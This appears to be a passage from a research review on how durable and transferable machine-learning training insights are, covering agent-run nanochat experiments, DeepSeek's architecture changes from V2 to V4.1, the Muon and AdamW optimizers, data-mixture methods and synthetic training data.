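In later work on nanochat, Karpathy tested whether many small improvements still help when combined in a larger model. In March 2026, he set an AI agent to edit the training code, run short experiments and keep the changes that helped. According to Kahn's *'The Karpathy Loop'* (2026), the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements.

The agent worked on a model with 12 layers. Karpathy then applied its 20 changes to one with 24 layers, and nanochat's *Leaderboard* records that the time needed to match GPT-2 fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80. That is a saving of 11%, or an average of about 0.6% per change. Together, the changes clearly helped the larger model too, but the total doesn't show whether all 20 contributed or a few produced most of the saving.

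For another round, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in the NanoGPT speedrun. He wrote on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, that this brought the time down to 1.65 hours. Some of the saving came from tuning settings, and some from new connections between parts of the network. But Karpathy found that some speedrun tricks didn't work in nanochat, although the models are similar, so even closely related projects can't always use each other's techniques.

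Settings transferred between model sizes less well than ideas did. Karpathy had tuned nanochat's batch size, the amount of text the model processes between updates, on a 12-layer model. The best value there was about half a million tokens, but a 26-layer model did better with a million. Karpathy replaced the fixed number with a formula that calculates the batch size from the model's depth. The write-up states that "small-scale tuning doesn't transfer". Karpathy still does much of the experimenting on small models because many ideas do transfer.

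### When insights help to find more insights

In the simplest form of research feedback, an insight reduces the compute each experiment needs. Suppose one such insight lets a developer run 10% more experiments on the same chips. If the next insight of equal value takes 5% more experiments to find than the last, it arrives sooner. If the easy ideas are gone and it takes 20% more, it arrives later, even though the first insight sped up the experiments.

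The savings may not reach the researchers. Amodei writes that companies spend all their gains in cost efficiency on training smarter models. And a technique that helps only in very large runs doesn't make small test runs cheaper.

Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Research Arena*, come closest to testing directly whether old discoveries help new research. They gave AI agents nine separate goals, such as making a model smaller or training it on less text. Each search could run up to 100 experiments of about ten minutes each. They then gave the collected discoveries to a new search that aimed only for lower loss, and trained the resulting model for an hour. That model reached a loss of 2.544, compared with 2.617 for the original program at the same number of operations.

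So ideas that agents found for one purpose were also useful for another, in a run six times as long. But the improvement is measured against the original program, so it includes any gains the new search might have found without the earlier discoveries. A second search with the same budget but no access to those discoveries would separate the two effects.

Borrowed ideas were also essential in Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026). The company let two agents, running on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, compete in a version of the speedrun where entrants can change only the optimizer and related settings. After about 10,000 training runs, the better agent reached the target loss in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry. It largely combined methods that people had published, some of them while the agents were working. When Prime Intellect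 required the agents to try only new ideas, neither improved on the baseline. Newer models may be more inventive. Chen, Ge and colleagues, who used later models, report several mechanisms that differ from published work, although many of the discoveries resemble it.

The agents also tended to add techniques and rarely tried removing any. Prime Intellect had the better agent test its recipe without each component and retune some settings. This saved about 20 more steps, because some components were doing harm. Techniques that each helped when first added therefore don't necessarily make a good recipe together.

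In the speedrun, each entrant can read everyone else's code and start from the latest record. A company that keeps its methods secret can build only on its own discoveries and on what others publish. Secrecy protects a lead, but if every developer adopts it, insights probably compound more slowly for all of them.

If research feedback were already strong, progress should be speeding up. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) examined seven public series of algorithmic improvements, including the speedrun, and found no clear acceleration by August 2026. Companies may be making faster progress in private, and a few have announced examples of this feedback. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that searches for better algorithms, sped up an important calculation in Gemini's architecture by 23%. This cut Gemini's training time by only 1%, because the calculation is a small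 part of training. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol ran a training process that made generating text more than 15% more efficient. That gain could help research as well as customers, since AI agents that run experiments also generate a lot of text.

Amodei suggests that a temporary lead could become durable, because AI systems can eventually help build smarter ones. This compounding depends on having a capable model, not only on knowing how to make one. A rival that stole the insights would still have to train the model, whereas one that stole the weights and had enough chips to run them could use the model for research immediately.

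## Which changes to architecture and optimizers survive into later models?

Most published changes to the transformer help little outside the project that produced them. In 2021, Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google rebuilt many proposed modifications in one codebase for *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* and found that most brought no meaningful improvement. Those that helped were mostly either minor changes or first developed in that codebase. The study is old and its models were small, but its results are a good reason not to judge durability by famous successes alone.

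A better test is whether a developer keeps a technique when it builds its next model. Companies with closed models rarely reveal this. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, publishes its models' weights and long technical reports, so outsiders can follow individual parts of its designs from V2 in 2024 to V4 and V4.1-Flash in 2026.

### The parts that went into V3

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 671 billion weights, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (the pieces into which a model splits text). The model kept mixture-of-experts layers and latent attention from DeepSeek-V2, and added a new way of balancing the experts and an extra training task, multi-token prediction.

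An ordinary transformer layer passes every token through the same large block of weights. A mixture-of-experts layer has many smaller blocks, called experts, and a router that scores how well each one suits the token. Only the highest-scoring experts process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs. V3 therefore uses only 37 billion of its weights for each token. DeepSeek's version, DeepSeekMoE, has many small experts instead of a few large ones, plus a shared expert that processes every token.

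If the router in a mixture-of-experts model sends most tokens to a few experts, the others learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle. Developers usually address this by adding an auxiliary loss, a penalty for uneven use, to the prediction loss. But a penalty strong enough to even out use can make the model worse, because training then optimizes partly for even use instead of good predictions.

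V3 balances the experts mainly without this penalty. When the router chooses experts, it adds a number called a bias to each expert's score. After each training step, the software lowers the bias of overloaded experts by a small fixed amount and raises the bias of underused ones. Suppose expert A scores 0.60 for some kind of token, expert B scores 0.58, and the router can pick only one. If each adjustment is 0.001 and A stays overloaded while B stays underused, the gap closes by 0.002 per step, and the router picks B after 11 steps. The bias affects only which expert is chosen, and the original score still determines how much that expert's output counts. DeepSeek also kept a very weak penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single passage.

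Latent attention saves memory when the model is running. To compare a new token with earlier ones, the model stores two lists of numbers for each earlier token, a key and a value, in the KV cache. A standard transformer has many attention heads, each with its own keys and values, so the cache becomes very large. Latent attention stores one short list per token, plus a small key that records position, and reconstructs every head's keys and values from these.

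In multi-token prediction, a small extra module learns to predict the token after the next one, which gives the model more to learn from each passage. After training, a developer can discard the module or use it to draft tokens for speculative decoding.

### Why million-token contexts changed attention

A model's context is the text it can process at once. With standard attention, a passage ten times as long requires about 100 times as many comparisons between tokens. Latent attention shrinks the entry stored for each token but doesn't reduce the number of entries or comparisons.

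This limitation became more serious when developers wanted models to reason at length and work as agents, which accumulate long records of files, searches and earlier steps. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) described standard attention as an obstacle to both deployment and post-training. V3.2 added an indexer, a small component that scores all the earlier tokens so that the main attention reads only the 2,048 with the highest scores. Near the end of a 128,000-token passage, that is less than 2% of the text. The indexer still compares every pair of tokens, but each comparison takes much less computation than in standard attention. Tests showed no substantial loss of ability.

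DeepSeek built this sparse attention on top of latent attention partly because it made V3.2 by continuing to train V3.1, which already used latent attention. V3.2 is therefore weak evidence that latent attention was still the best design. V4 is a better test because DeepSeek trained it from scratch and could have chosen a different kind of attention.

It chose differently. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), most layers alternate between two new kinds of attention:

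- **Compressed sparse attention** merges the cache entries of every four tokens into one, then uses an indexer like V3.2's to select among them. A million tokens become 250,000 entries, of which V4-Pro, the larger of the two V4 models, reads 1,024.
- **Heavily compressed attention** merges every 128 tokens into one entry. A million tokens become about 7,800 entries, and the model reads all of them.

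Both also read the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, because recent text usually matters most. With a million-token context, V4-Pro needs 27% as many operations per token as V3.2 and 10% as much cache, even though it uses more weights per token (49 billion instead of 37 billion).

Latent attention still compresses as well as it ever did, but it could not provide the kind of saving that DeepSeek needed by 2026. The complete design has been superseded, but some of its ideas remain in V4, which still uses compressed lists of numbers to produce its queries (the numbers that the model compares with the stored keys) and still lets all heads share one stored entry.

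The next model changed attention again. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) describes a design that drops heavily compressed attention and lets groups of layers share cache entries. DeepSeek explains that a developer can shrink the cache by making each entry smaller, storing fewer entries for a given text, or letting fewer layers keep their own. These savings multiply, so halving all three would leave an eighth of the cache. V4.1-Flash uses 890 bytes per token, 1/437 of what DeepSeek's first model used. A million tokens therefore take about 0.9 gigabytes instead of roughly 390.

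The idea of sparse attention lasted longer than the procedure for training it. V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model, used ordinary attention for its first trillion training tokens and later went through a short warm-up stage for the indexer. V4.1-Flash used sparse attention from the start, so V4's warm-up schedule was unnecessary, but it was still useful to know that an indexer can select what the model attends to.

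### What V4 kept, and why

| Part | First DeepSeek version with it | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMoE layers | V2 | Still used in V4.1-Flash, after small changes to the router |
| Latent attention | V2 | Kept in V3 and V3.2, replaced in V4 |
| Balancing without an auxiliary loss | V3 | Kept in V4; V4.1-Flash balances text and images separately |
| Multi-token prediction | V3 | Unchanged in V4, left out of V4.1-Flash's main pre-training |
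| Sparse attention with an indexer | V3.2 | Combined with compression in V4, simplified in V4.1-Flash |
| Heavily compressed attention | V4 | Dropped in V4.1-Flash |
| Manifold-constrained hyper-connections | V4 | Kept in V4.1-Flash in a cheaper form |
| Muon optimizer | V4 | Kept in V4.1-Flash, with some changes |

The mixture-of-experts design has lasted longest. For V4, DeepSeek changed the formula for the router's scores and removed a limit on how many machines a token's experts could occupy. It also made the first three layers assign experts by a fixed rule based on the token's identity. That rule apparently lasted only one model, since V4.1-Flash uses standard DeepSeekMoE layers throughout.

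The original multi-token prediction module provided an extra training signal and made generation faster. V4.1-Flash instead gets its faster generation from DSpark, a newer drafting module that DeepSeek trains after the main pre-training. The extra training signal is no longer part of the recipe.

Hyper-connections replace the residual connection, a much older part of the transformer. With a residual connection, each layer adds its output to a running list of numbers that it passes to the next layer. Hyper-connections keep several such lists and learn how to mix them. DeepSeek found that training with the published design often became unstable when it stacked many of these layers, and made the design usable in deep models by adding one constraint. The mixing proportions must be non-negative and add up to 1 in every row and column, so repeated mixing cannot amplify the numbers.

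Survival in a later model does not prove that a technique still brings its original gain. DeepSeek writes of V4 that "to minimize risk, we retained many preliminarily validated components and tricks". It adds that this made the architecture relatively complex, and that it plans to reduce future designs to their essentials. Keeping a harmless part is much cheaper than testing it properly, which would mean training large models without it. V4 may therefore have kept some parts only because nobody had a strong reason to remove them.

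Keeping a component can also require new work. DeepSeek never had to return to an earlier checkpoint while training V3. V4's loss sometimes spiked, and DeepSeek traced the spikes to extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers, which the router seemed to make worse. It fixed this by capping certain values inside the experts and, when the loss spiked, temporarily using a slightly older copy of the weights to choose experts. DeepSeek says it doesn't fully understand why these fixes work. A rival with only the V3 design could have met the same problem at V4's scale and had to find its own solution.

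### How far other developers adopted the same parts

General ideas have spread further than DeepSeek's exact versions of them. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of how fast hardware can run language models, describes small routed experts in both DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 4. But it contrasts DeepSeek's latent attention with the grouped-query attention in Llama models, where several heads share the same keys and values. Grouped-query attention saves less memory than latent attention. Meta could adopt experts without DeepSeek's attention because the two are separate parts of each layer.

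Other developers have also imitated sparse attention and built competing designs. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026), from another developer, cites DeepSeek's V3.2 and presents a design that spreads the indexing work across layers. DeepSeek credits outside researchers with showing that several layers can reuse one indexer's selection, an idea it built into V4.1-Flash. In this part of the field, a developer can adopt others' improvements to its own idea within about a year of introducing it. DeepSeek also took V4's limit on extreme values from published work by OpenAI.

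Adoption is a rough measure of a technique's value. A developer may reject a good technique because another suits its code and chips better, or adopt a mediocre one because a successful model used it. Adoption is stronger evidence when several developers keep a technique for a second model, and the clearest recent example is an optimizer.

### How Muon differs from AdamW

AdamW is a version of Adam, the usual optimizer for transformers. For each weight, it keeps a running average of recent gradients (the directions of change) and another of their squares. It divides the first by the square root of the second, which stops weights with large gradients from changing far more than the rest. It also shrinks every weight slightly at each training step (weight decay).

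AdamW handles each weight separately, although most weights belong to matrices, grids of numbers that a layer uses together. Muon, the optimizer from the NanoGPT speedrun, treats each matrix as a whole. For example, a matrix of four weights might have an average gradient with the rows (5.05, 4.95) and (4.95, 5.05). This gradient is the sum of a strong pattern, in which all four weights move together, and a pattern 100 times weaker, in which the weights on one diagonal rise while the other two fall.

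On its first step, AdamW turns each number into roughly 1, which gives the rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) and erases the weak pattern. Muon gives both patterns equal strength, which produces the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). The model can then learn from weak patterns that AdamW would have erased. Finding the patterns exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates the result with a few matrix multiplications. Developers usually combine the two optimizers. For V4, DeepSeek used Muon for most weights but kept AdamW for a few parts, such as the table that turns tokens into numbers.

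### Two studies with different answers

Early reports claimed that Muon and similar optimizers were up to twice as fast as AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested AdamW and ten alternatives on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights. They measured how much more text AdamW would need to reach the same loss as each alternative. For models of up to about 0.5 billion weights, they searched separately for each optimizer's best settings.

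Wen and colleagues found no optimizer more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. Muon's advantage fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion weights, and at that size it no longer improved the model's average score on other tests. They extended their fitted curves to 7 billion weights and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW. They attribute many earlier claims of larger speedups to badly tuned comparisons. In one widely copied recipe, changing only the learning rate made AdamW twice as fast.

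Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, found that Muon and two related optimizers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW as models grew from 190 million weights to 1.4 billion. When they scaled the optimizers' settings incorrectly, the advantage quickly vanished as the models grew.

Hyperparameter transfer means tuning the settings on a small model and calculating the right ones for a large model. Qiu and colleagues built on a set of rules called μP, which aims to make each training step change a layer's output by about the same amount however wide the layer is. A wider layer adds up more inputs. AdamW changes each weight by a similar amount, so the combined effect grows with the number of inputs, and the learning rate has to fall to compensate. Muon already limits the effect of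 the whole grid. The rules for the learning rate η are therefore different:

- AdamW: η ∝ 1/(number of inputs)
- Muon: η ∝ √(number of outputs / number of inputs)

If a developer makes every layer eight times as wide, AdamW's learning rate should be divided by eight, but Muon's should stay the same. Applying AdamW's rule to Muon would make the learning rate eight times too small. Such errors matter because loss falls slowly as compute grows. Qiu and colleagues calculate that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in compute.

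They suspect that poorly chosen settings explain most of the disagreement between studies, which is plausible but unproven. Wen and colleagues chose settings for their largest models with a formula based on model size and the amount of text, rather than simply copying old settings. A full search with AdamW at 1.2 billion weights confirmed the formula's predictions. They do not describe a similar check for Muon, so its learning rate could have been slightly wrong. The studies also used different training text and different amounts of it.

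The size of the training batch can change the ranking too. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) tested models of up to 720 million weights and found that two refinements of AdamW beat Muon. Wen and colleagues think this happened largely because that paper's most carefully tuned runs used much smaller batches than their own. The best optimizer could therefore differ between a developer with a few chips and one with thousands.

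### Settings that expire and rules that last

If Qiu and colleagues are right, Muon itself carries over to larger models but some of its settings don't, so a developer needs to keep the rule for calculating them. But Wen and colleagues found that most settings either mattered little or kept the same best value across model sizes. As models grew, Muon needed only its learning rate retuned, while AdamW also needed changes to its warm-up period, weight decay and batch size. Similarly, DeepSeek used the same weight decay and momentum (which controls how long earlier gradients influence Muon's updates) for V4-Flash, V4-Pro and V4.1-Flash, but a different peak learning rate for each.

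A learning rate tuned for one optimizer can remain useful after a switch to another. DeepSeek rescales Muon's updates to about the typical size of AdamW's, which lets it reuse its old AdamW learning rates. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026), on training large mixture-of-experts models, uses nearly the same conversion, multiplying Muon's learning rate by 0.2 times the square root of the weight matrix's longer side. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the factor is 0.2 × 64 = 12.8.

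Qiu and colleagues call this conversion incorrect because it does not follow the scaling rule they derived for Muon. DeepSeek used it successfully on a model with 1.6 trillion weights, but it may still lose some of Muon's advantage. A developer that found a better rule could gain from it without changing the optimizer.

### Muon in very large models

In 2025, Wen and colleagues named Kimi K2 as the notable exception to developers' continued preference for AdamW. Its developer had first tested Muon on Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion weights. According to *MuonAll* (2025), adding AdamW's weight decay and carefully adjusting the size of the updates made this work. These small changes helped turn Muon, which came from a competition on tiny models, into a method that developers could trust with an expensive training run.

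By late 2026, three developers had carried Muon from an earlier model into a later one, each with changes. DeepSeek kept it for V4.1-Flash but began applying it to each attention head's weights separately, because different heads need different corrections. DeepSeek reports that this works better than plain Muon, and that the developers of GLM 5 and Kimi-K3, who had both used Muon in earlier models, found the same. Smaller projects also use Muon. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which trains Portuguese language models, adopted it after a trial on 25 billion tokens in which it made training steadier.

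DeepSeek's use of Muon to train V4-Pro is strong evidence that the optimizer carries over to later models. It also counts against the prediction that Muon would fall behind AdamW at 7 billion weights, since V4-Pro is more than 200 times that size. But it doesn't show that the speedup is still 1.4×. Few developers could afford to train such a model twice to compare optimizers, and DeepSeek also values Muon for its stability, which could justify using it even if the speedup were smaller.

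The best direct comparison on a fairly large model favors a modified Muon over the original. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) repeats Wen and colleagues' set-up and again finds that plain Muon saves only about 10% at 1.2 billion weights. A variant that holds the size of each weight matrix fixed, instead of using weight decay, saves 20% to 30%, and its advantage grows with longer training. The variant still beat AdamW at 8 billion weights, although the researchers chose the settings for both by hand. The decline that Wen and colleagues measured may therefore be real for plain Muon but avoidable with a modified version.

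Pre-training loss may also be the wrong measure for choosing an optimizer. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, compared models after fine-tuning, a further round of training on a narrower task. Muon did better when the models had been pre-trained on relatively little text, but AdamW overtook it once they had been pre-trained on enough. Larger models reached that point with less text per weight. If the same happens in the largest models, a developer that judges optimizers by pre-training loss could keep Muon for several generations and get a slightly worse fine-tuned model each time than AdamW would have produced.

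## Do data-mixture methods still work when the data changes?

A developer may keep the same architecture for years but change its training text several times while preparing a single model. Teams add new collections, drop weak ones and clean the same documents again with better software, and any of these changes can alter the best data mixture. How much earlier work survives depends on whether the developer wants to keep the chosen ratios (such as 60% web text and 40% code), the method for finding them, or the files of cleaned or generated text. The developer can run the method again on different text. RAND's definition of an insight excludes raw datasets, but the know-how for cleaning and generating text fits it well.

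### How developers find a mixture

Nobody can afford to train a large model on every plausible mixture. Developers instead train proxy models, small models that help predict which choices will work in a large one. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, describe the usual method and the version they developed for Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. They divide the text into domains, which can be sources, such as Wikipedia, or topics, such as health. The method then has three steps:

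1. Train many proxy models, each on a different mixture, and test them all. Olmix uses models with 30 million weights, trained on 3 billion tokens each.
2. Fit a formula that predicts test results from the mixture.
3. Use the formula to find the mixture with the best predicted results, including mixtures that no proxy model has tried.

Olmix fits a separate formula for each of 52 tests of maths, coding and general knowledge:

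predicted error on test i = cᵢ + exp(Aᵢ₁p₁ + Aᵢ₂p₂ + … + Aᵢₘpₘ)

Here pⱼ is the share of domain j, and m is the number of domains. Aᵢⱼ measures how domain j affects test i, and lower values mean it helps more. The constant cᵢ is the error that no mixture removes. The lower the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, the higher the error.

The number of proxy models needed grows in proportion to the number of domains. Chen and colleagues recommend at least 3(m + 1) for m domains, which is 75 for 24 domains and 195 for 64. They also found that the mixture with the best predicted results was not the best in practice, because the prediction formula is imperfect. Adding a small penalty for straying from the domains' natural proportions gave better models. This know-how does not depend on any particular collection of text.

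The ratios are more fragile, since a good mixture can become unusable just because the next training run is longer. Repeating the same text too often makes a model worse, so Olmix limits each domain's share to kNⱼ/R, where Nⱼ is the domain's available tokens, R is the length of the training run in tokens, and k is the number of repeats allowed. With k = 4, a 50-billion-token domain can fill up to 20% of a 1-trillion-token run, but only 3.3% of a 6-trillion-token run.

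### Reusing ratios through five updates

Chen and colleagues tested how much of an old mixture they could keep as the data changed. They started with web text divided into 24 topics, then made five updates modelled on real development work. They added code in 15 programming languages, added six other collections (mostly scientific and mathematical), reformatted the tables and references in a set of scientific PDFs, removed a collection of algebra code, and split the PDFs into 21 topics. After these updates, the data had 64 domains.

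The shortcut fixes the relative proportions of the domains that an update doesn't change and treats them as a single domain. Suppose three domains have shares of 25%, 25% and 50%, and the developer adds a fourth. The developer then only needs proxy models to find the best split between the old group and the new domain. If that split is 40% for the old group and 60% for the new domain, the final shares are 10%, 10%, 20% and 60%.

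They judged the results by training models with 1 billion weights on 100 billion tokens. The table shows the improvement in average error over a model trained on each domain in proportion to its size.

| Approach | Proxy runs over all five updates | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute every ratio, large budget | 832 | 12.2% |
| Recompute every ratio, small budget | 216 to 272 | 10.8% |
| Keep the old proxy runs and add new ones | 268 | 11.4% |
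| Reuse all unaffected ratios | 216 | 11.6% |
| Reuse most unaffected ratios | 272 | 12.0% |

Reusing all the unaffected ratios kept 95% of the gain from full recomputation with 74% fewer proxy runs. Partial reuse kept 98% with 67% fewer. However, these savings are measured against full recomputation with a generous budget of runs. Recomputing everything with about as few runs as the reuse methods still achieved 89% of the best gain, so reusing the old ratios was useful but far from essential.

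Having a good mixture mattered much more than how the team found it. A model trained on the best mixture from partial reuse reached the baseline's final performance in about 20,000 training steps instead of 61,000, roughly a 3× gain. But all five updates came from preparing one model, and the test models were small. The experiment doesn't show that ratios from one model generation still suit the next, which may train on several times as much text.

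### When old ratios stop working

Reuse costs little if the best proportions among the old domains stay the same after the update. Chen and colleagues prove a limit on the damage, assuming that their formula for test results is correct:

extra error from reuse ≤ C × κ × (distance between the old ratios and the new best ones)

C is a constant, and κ, which they call coupling, is large when the reused domains and the recomputed ones affect the same tests. If either κ or the distance is close to zero, reuse barely lowers performance. To check this, they deliberately reused bad ratios, and performance fell as the distance from the best ratios grew.

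Coupling caused problems when code was added to the web text. One of the 24 web topics, software development, helps with many of the same tests as a code collection. Adding the code greatly changed that topic's best share, while the other leading topics kept much the same proportions. Recomputing the software topic along with the code removed much of the loss. This kind of partial reuse depends on choosing which domains to recompute, and Chen and colleagues have no general automatic method for that. The choice was obvious in this example, but in others it could take experience with the data, which is harder to copy than a list of ratios.

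The damage also depends on how much of the new text a developer uses. If the new domains take up a large share of the best mixture, the best proportions among the old domains are more likely to change. A small new collection can't do much harm, even if it is very good, because the limit on repeating text keeps its share low.

### Can a small model choose for a large one?

Choosing a mixture with small proxy models only works if large models rank the mixtures in roughly the same order as the proxies do. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, identifies this as the core assumption of RegMix, a widely used earlier method. Chen and colleagues tested it by training proxy models and 1-billion-weight models on the same mixtures and comparing the rankings. The rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was only 0.73 for proxies with 1 million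 weights and about 0.9 for those with 15 million or more.

The RegMix paper had recommended proxy models with 1 million weights. Chen and colleagues examined its public code and found that the models had closer to 15 million. A rival who followed the paper instead of the code could have concluded that a sound method didn't work.

Other experiments found that mixture rankings carry over between model sizes. *Domain2Vec* (2025) mixed two text collections in different proportions and found that the ranking of the mixtures hardly changed between models of 83 million and 1.6 billion weights, although it varied a lot with the text used for testing. In *MergeMix* (2026), a mixture chosen with an 8-billion-weight model beat a hand-tuned one when used for a 16-billion-weight model. But the second model was only twice as large, and beating a hand-tuned mixture doesn't show that it was the best available.

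Over a wider range of sizes, the best mixture does seem to move. Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, studied mid-training, a later stage in which developers use smaller amounts of carefully chosen text. They fitted a formula to mixture-of-experts models with up to 7 billion weights, then used it to choose a mixture for one with 55 billion:

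loss = C + Σ Kᵢ / (sᵢ^αᵢ × M^βᵢ)

M is the model's size, and sᵢ is the share of text that teaches content of kind i. The exponent βᵢ can differ between kinds of content, so a larger model may improve faster on some than on others. The best shares then change with M. In this case, larger models needed more text rich in factual knowledge and less maths and code.

On the 55-billion-weight model, the new mixture scored 0.532 on a weighted average of seven tests. A mixture optimized on small models without allowing for size scored 0.514, and the best hand-designed one scored 0.496. The small-model mixture therefore achieved about half of the new mixture's improvement over the hand-designed one.

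Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, offer an explanation in which domains share common skills, such as basic grammar and arithmetic, but differ in their rarer ones. A model with limited capacity learns the common skills first. A larger model can also learn rarer skills, and specialised skills from different domains compete for the extra capacity. Useful skills run out faster in some domains than in others, so the best use of that capacity can vary.

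### Errors that come from the experiment

Some apparent effects of scale come from how researchers run their small experiments. *Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues, 2026) shows this happening when good text is scarce. Suppose a developer has 100 million tokens of excellent text and wants it to fill 20% of a 10-billion-token run. Each passage will appear 20 times. In a test run one-sixteenth as long, with the same 20% share, each passage appears only 1.25 times on average, so the test misses most of the harm from repetition. The developer can fix this by also cutting the excellent text to one-sixteenth for the test, so that each passage again appears 20 times.

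Zhou and colleagues tried both approaches with a model of 1.17 billion weights, mixing a small set of Wikipedia articles with web text. The ordinary short test gave an estimate of the best share of web text that was off by 85 percentage points. With matched repetition, the error fell to 10 points. Model size cannot explain the difference, because it was the same in every run.

The correction helps most when a developer can run only one short test. Fitting a trend to ordinary tests of two different lengths reduced the error to 9 points and used 19% as many tokens as the full run. For the smallest model, with 30 million weights, a single test with matched repetition did worse than an ordinary one.

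The learning rate can also change which dataset looks better. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation*, compared a well-known text collection with a version that removed duplicates more strictly. The original produced the better small model at one common learning rate, but the stricter version did at a slightly higher rate. Researchers often use the same settings for every dataset to keep the comparison fair. This can favour whichever dataset suits those settings, even though the team that trains the large model will tune them to the chosen data.

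Wang and colleagues recommend training the proxies with a learning rate far too small for normal use. To see why, consider one training step with learning rate η:

change in test loss ≈ −η × (how well the training text's direction matches the test's) + η² × (an effect of curvature)

When η is tiny, the second term almost disappears, so the ranking depends mainly on how relevant the text is to the test. Wang and colleagues tried this on 23 datasets, using proxies with 125 million weights and carefully tuned target models with 1 billion. The rank correlation rose above 0.95.

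These corrections make the general method look durable, because researchers still train small models on different mixtures and extrapolate, even after finding mistakes in how they chose proxy sizes, repeats and learning rates. A developer could apply the corrected procedure to new text, but would have to start again if it had kept only the ratios from an earlier model. Most of the evidence, though, comes from target models with around 1 billion weights, and the largest here, with 55 billion, uses only 1.2 billion of them for each token.

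### Is most algorithmic progress really data progress?

Better training text may improve models more than all the work on architectures and optimizers. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that forecasters wrongly credit algorithms with all progress that extra compute doesn't explain. Millidge's main example is Qwen3, which performs far better than Llama 2 despite a nearly identical architecture and training set-up. Llama 2 learned mostly from lightly filtered web pages, whereas Qwen3 also learned from large amounts of generated maths, code and questions resembling the tests. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply human-written data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, and Millidge estimates that most of it came from leading AI developers.

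The Qwen3 comparison isn't a controlled experiment, because Qwen3 also trained on more text. Millidge admits to arguing mainly from experience and suggests testing old and new model recipes on both old and new data. Dwarkesh Podcast later reported an experiment of this kind, the one that found a 12.0× gain from newer text and 3.7× from newer recipes.

Gundlach disagrees and credits much of the gain since GPT-2 to better use of text rather than better text. Karpathy matched GPT-2's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, with less than 30 billion tokens of newer text. GPT-2 apparently trained on about 100 billion, so the reduction appears to be three- to fourfold. But part of that reduction came from repeating text less and from a better balance between model size and the amount of text. Gundlach guesses that better text alone, with the amount held fixed,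 contributed 2× to 4×.

Repeated training text probably doesn't explain the 12.0× figure, though it is a good objection to comparisons with the original GPT-2. The figure comes from training runs of 10¹⁹ operations. Under the Chinchilla rule, usually read as about 20 tokens per weight, a run of that size requires roughly 6 billion tokens. The 2019 collection had about 9 billion, so there was little need to repeat text.

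The choice of tests is a more serious problem for the 12.0× figure. The experiment used ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. Models trained on the Pile, a varied collection that includes code, patents and legal opinions, scored much worse on them than models trained on the older 2019 collection of web pages. The Pile models might have done better on tests of coding or law. Gundlach makes a similar point about HellaSwag, and is more sympathetic to Millidge's claim when it is applied to specialised tests, such as advanced maths.

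Scale could also change the balance. According to Dwarkesh Podcast, small models may gain more from careful filtering because they have little capacity to waste, while large ones can tolerate poorer text. Many architecture improvements keep large runs stable or make them affordable, benefits that small experiments barely measure. Millidge's claim is therefore plausible for small models' recent progress on familiar tests, but too strong in general. Epoch AI's Ho thinks better data and scale-dependent insights both matter, but isn't convinced that either fully accounts for the estimated pace.

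Newer text generally helped old recipes as well as new ones, which is the most useful result for judging durability. A developer that replaces its architecture can probably keep its text. But the text may lose value if customers want different abilities or if the next model is large enough to need less filtering. Better selection also can't keep helping forever, because most of the collections in the experiment are selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and developers can pick out its best pages only once.

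### Does synthetic data go out of date?

Developers can get more training text by having models write it. One way is rephrasing, in which a model rewrites an existing document, for example as a tutorial or a set of questions and answers. The document supplies most of the facts, so the model needs to understand and reorganise them but doesn't need to know them already. The evidence suggests that stronger models don't always write better rephrased text, so a new model won't necessarily make the existing stock obsolete.

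*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) trained about 200 models to compare text written by Llama 3 models of three sizes. Text from the 8-billion-weight model was consistently better than text from the 3-billion one. Text from the 70-billion model was no better than the 8-billion model's, and for one style of rephrasing it was consistently worse. Rephrased text alone trained models no faster than ordinary web text, but a mixture of one-third rephrased and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster in larger runs.

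*BeyondWeb* (2025) gave the same rewriting instructions to four models of different ability. Three produced text of almost equal value, and the best came from OLMo-2-7B, which had the lowest score of the four on general tests. Datology AI, the company behind the study, reports that quality improved as the rewriting model grew from 1 billion to 3 billion weights and levelled off by 8 billion. The company's business is preparing training data, so it has an interest in showing that cheap models are good enough. But *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data* (2026) tested Gemma 3 models ranging from 270 million to 27 billion weights and found no benefit from going beyond 1 billion.

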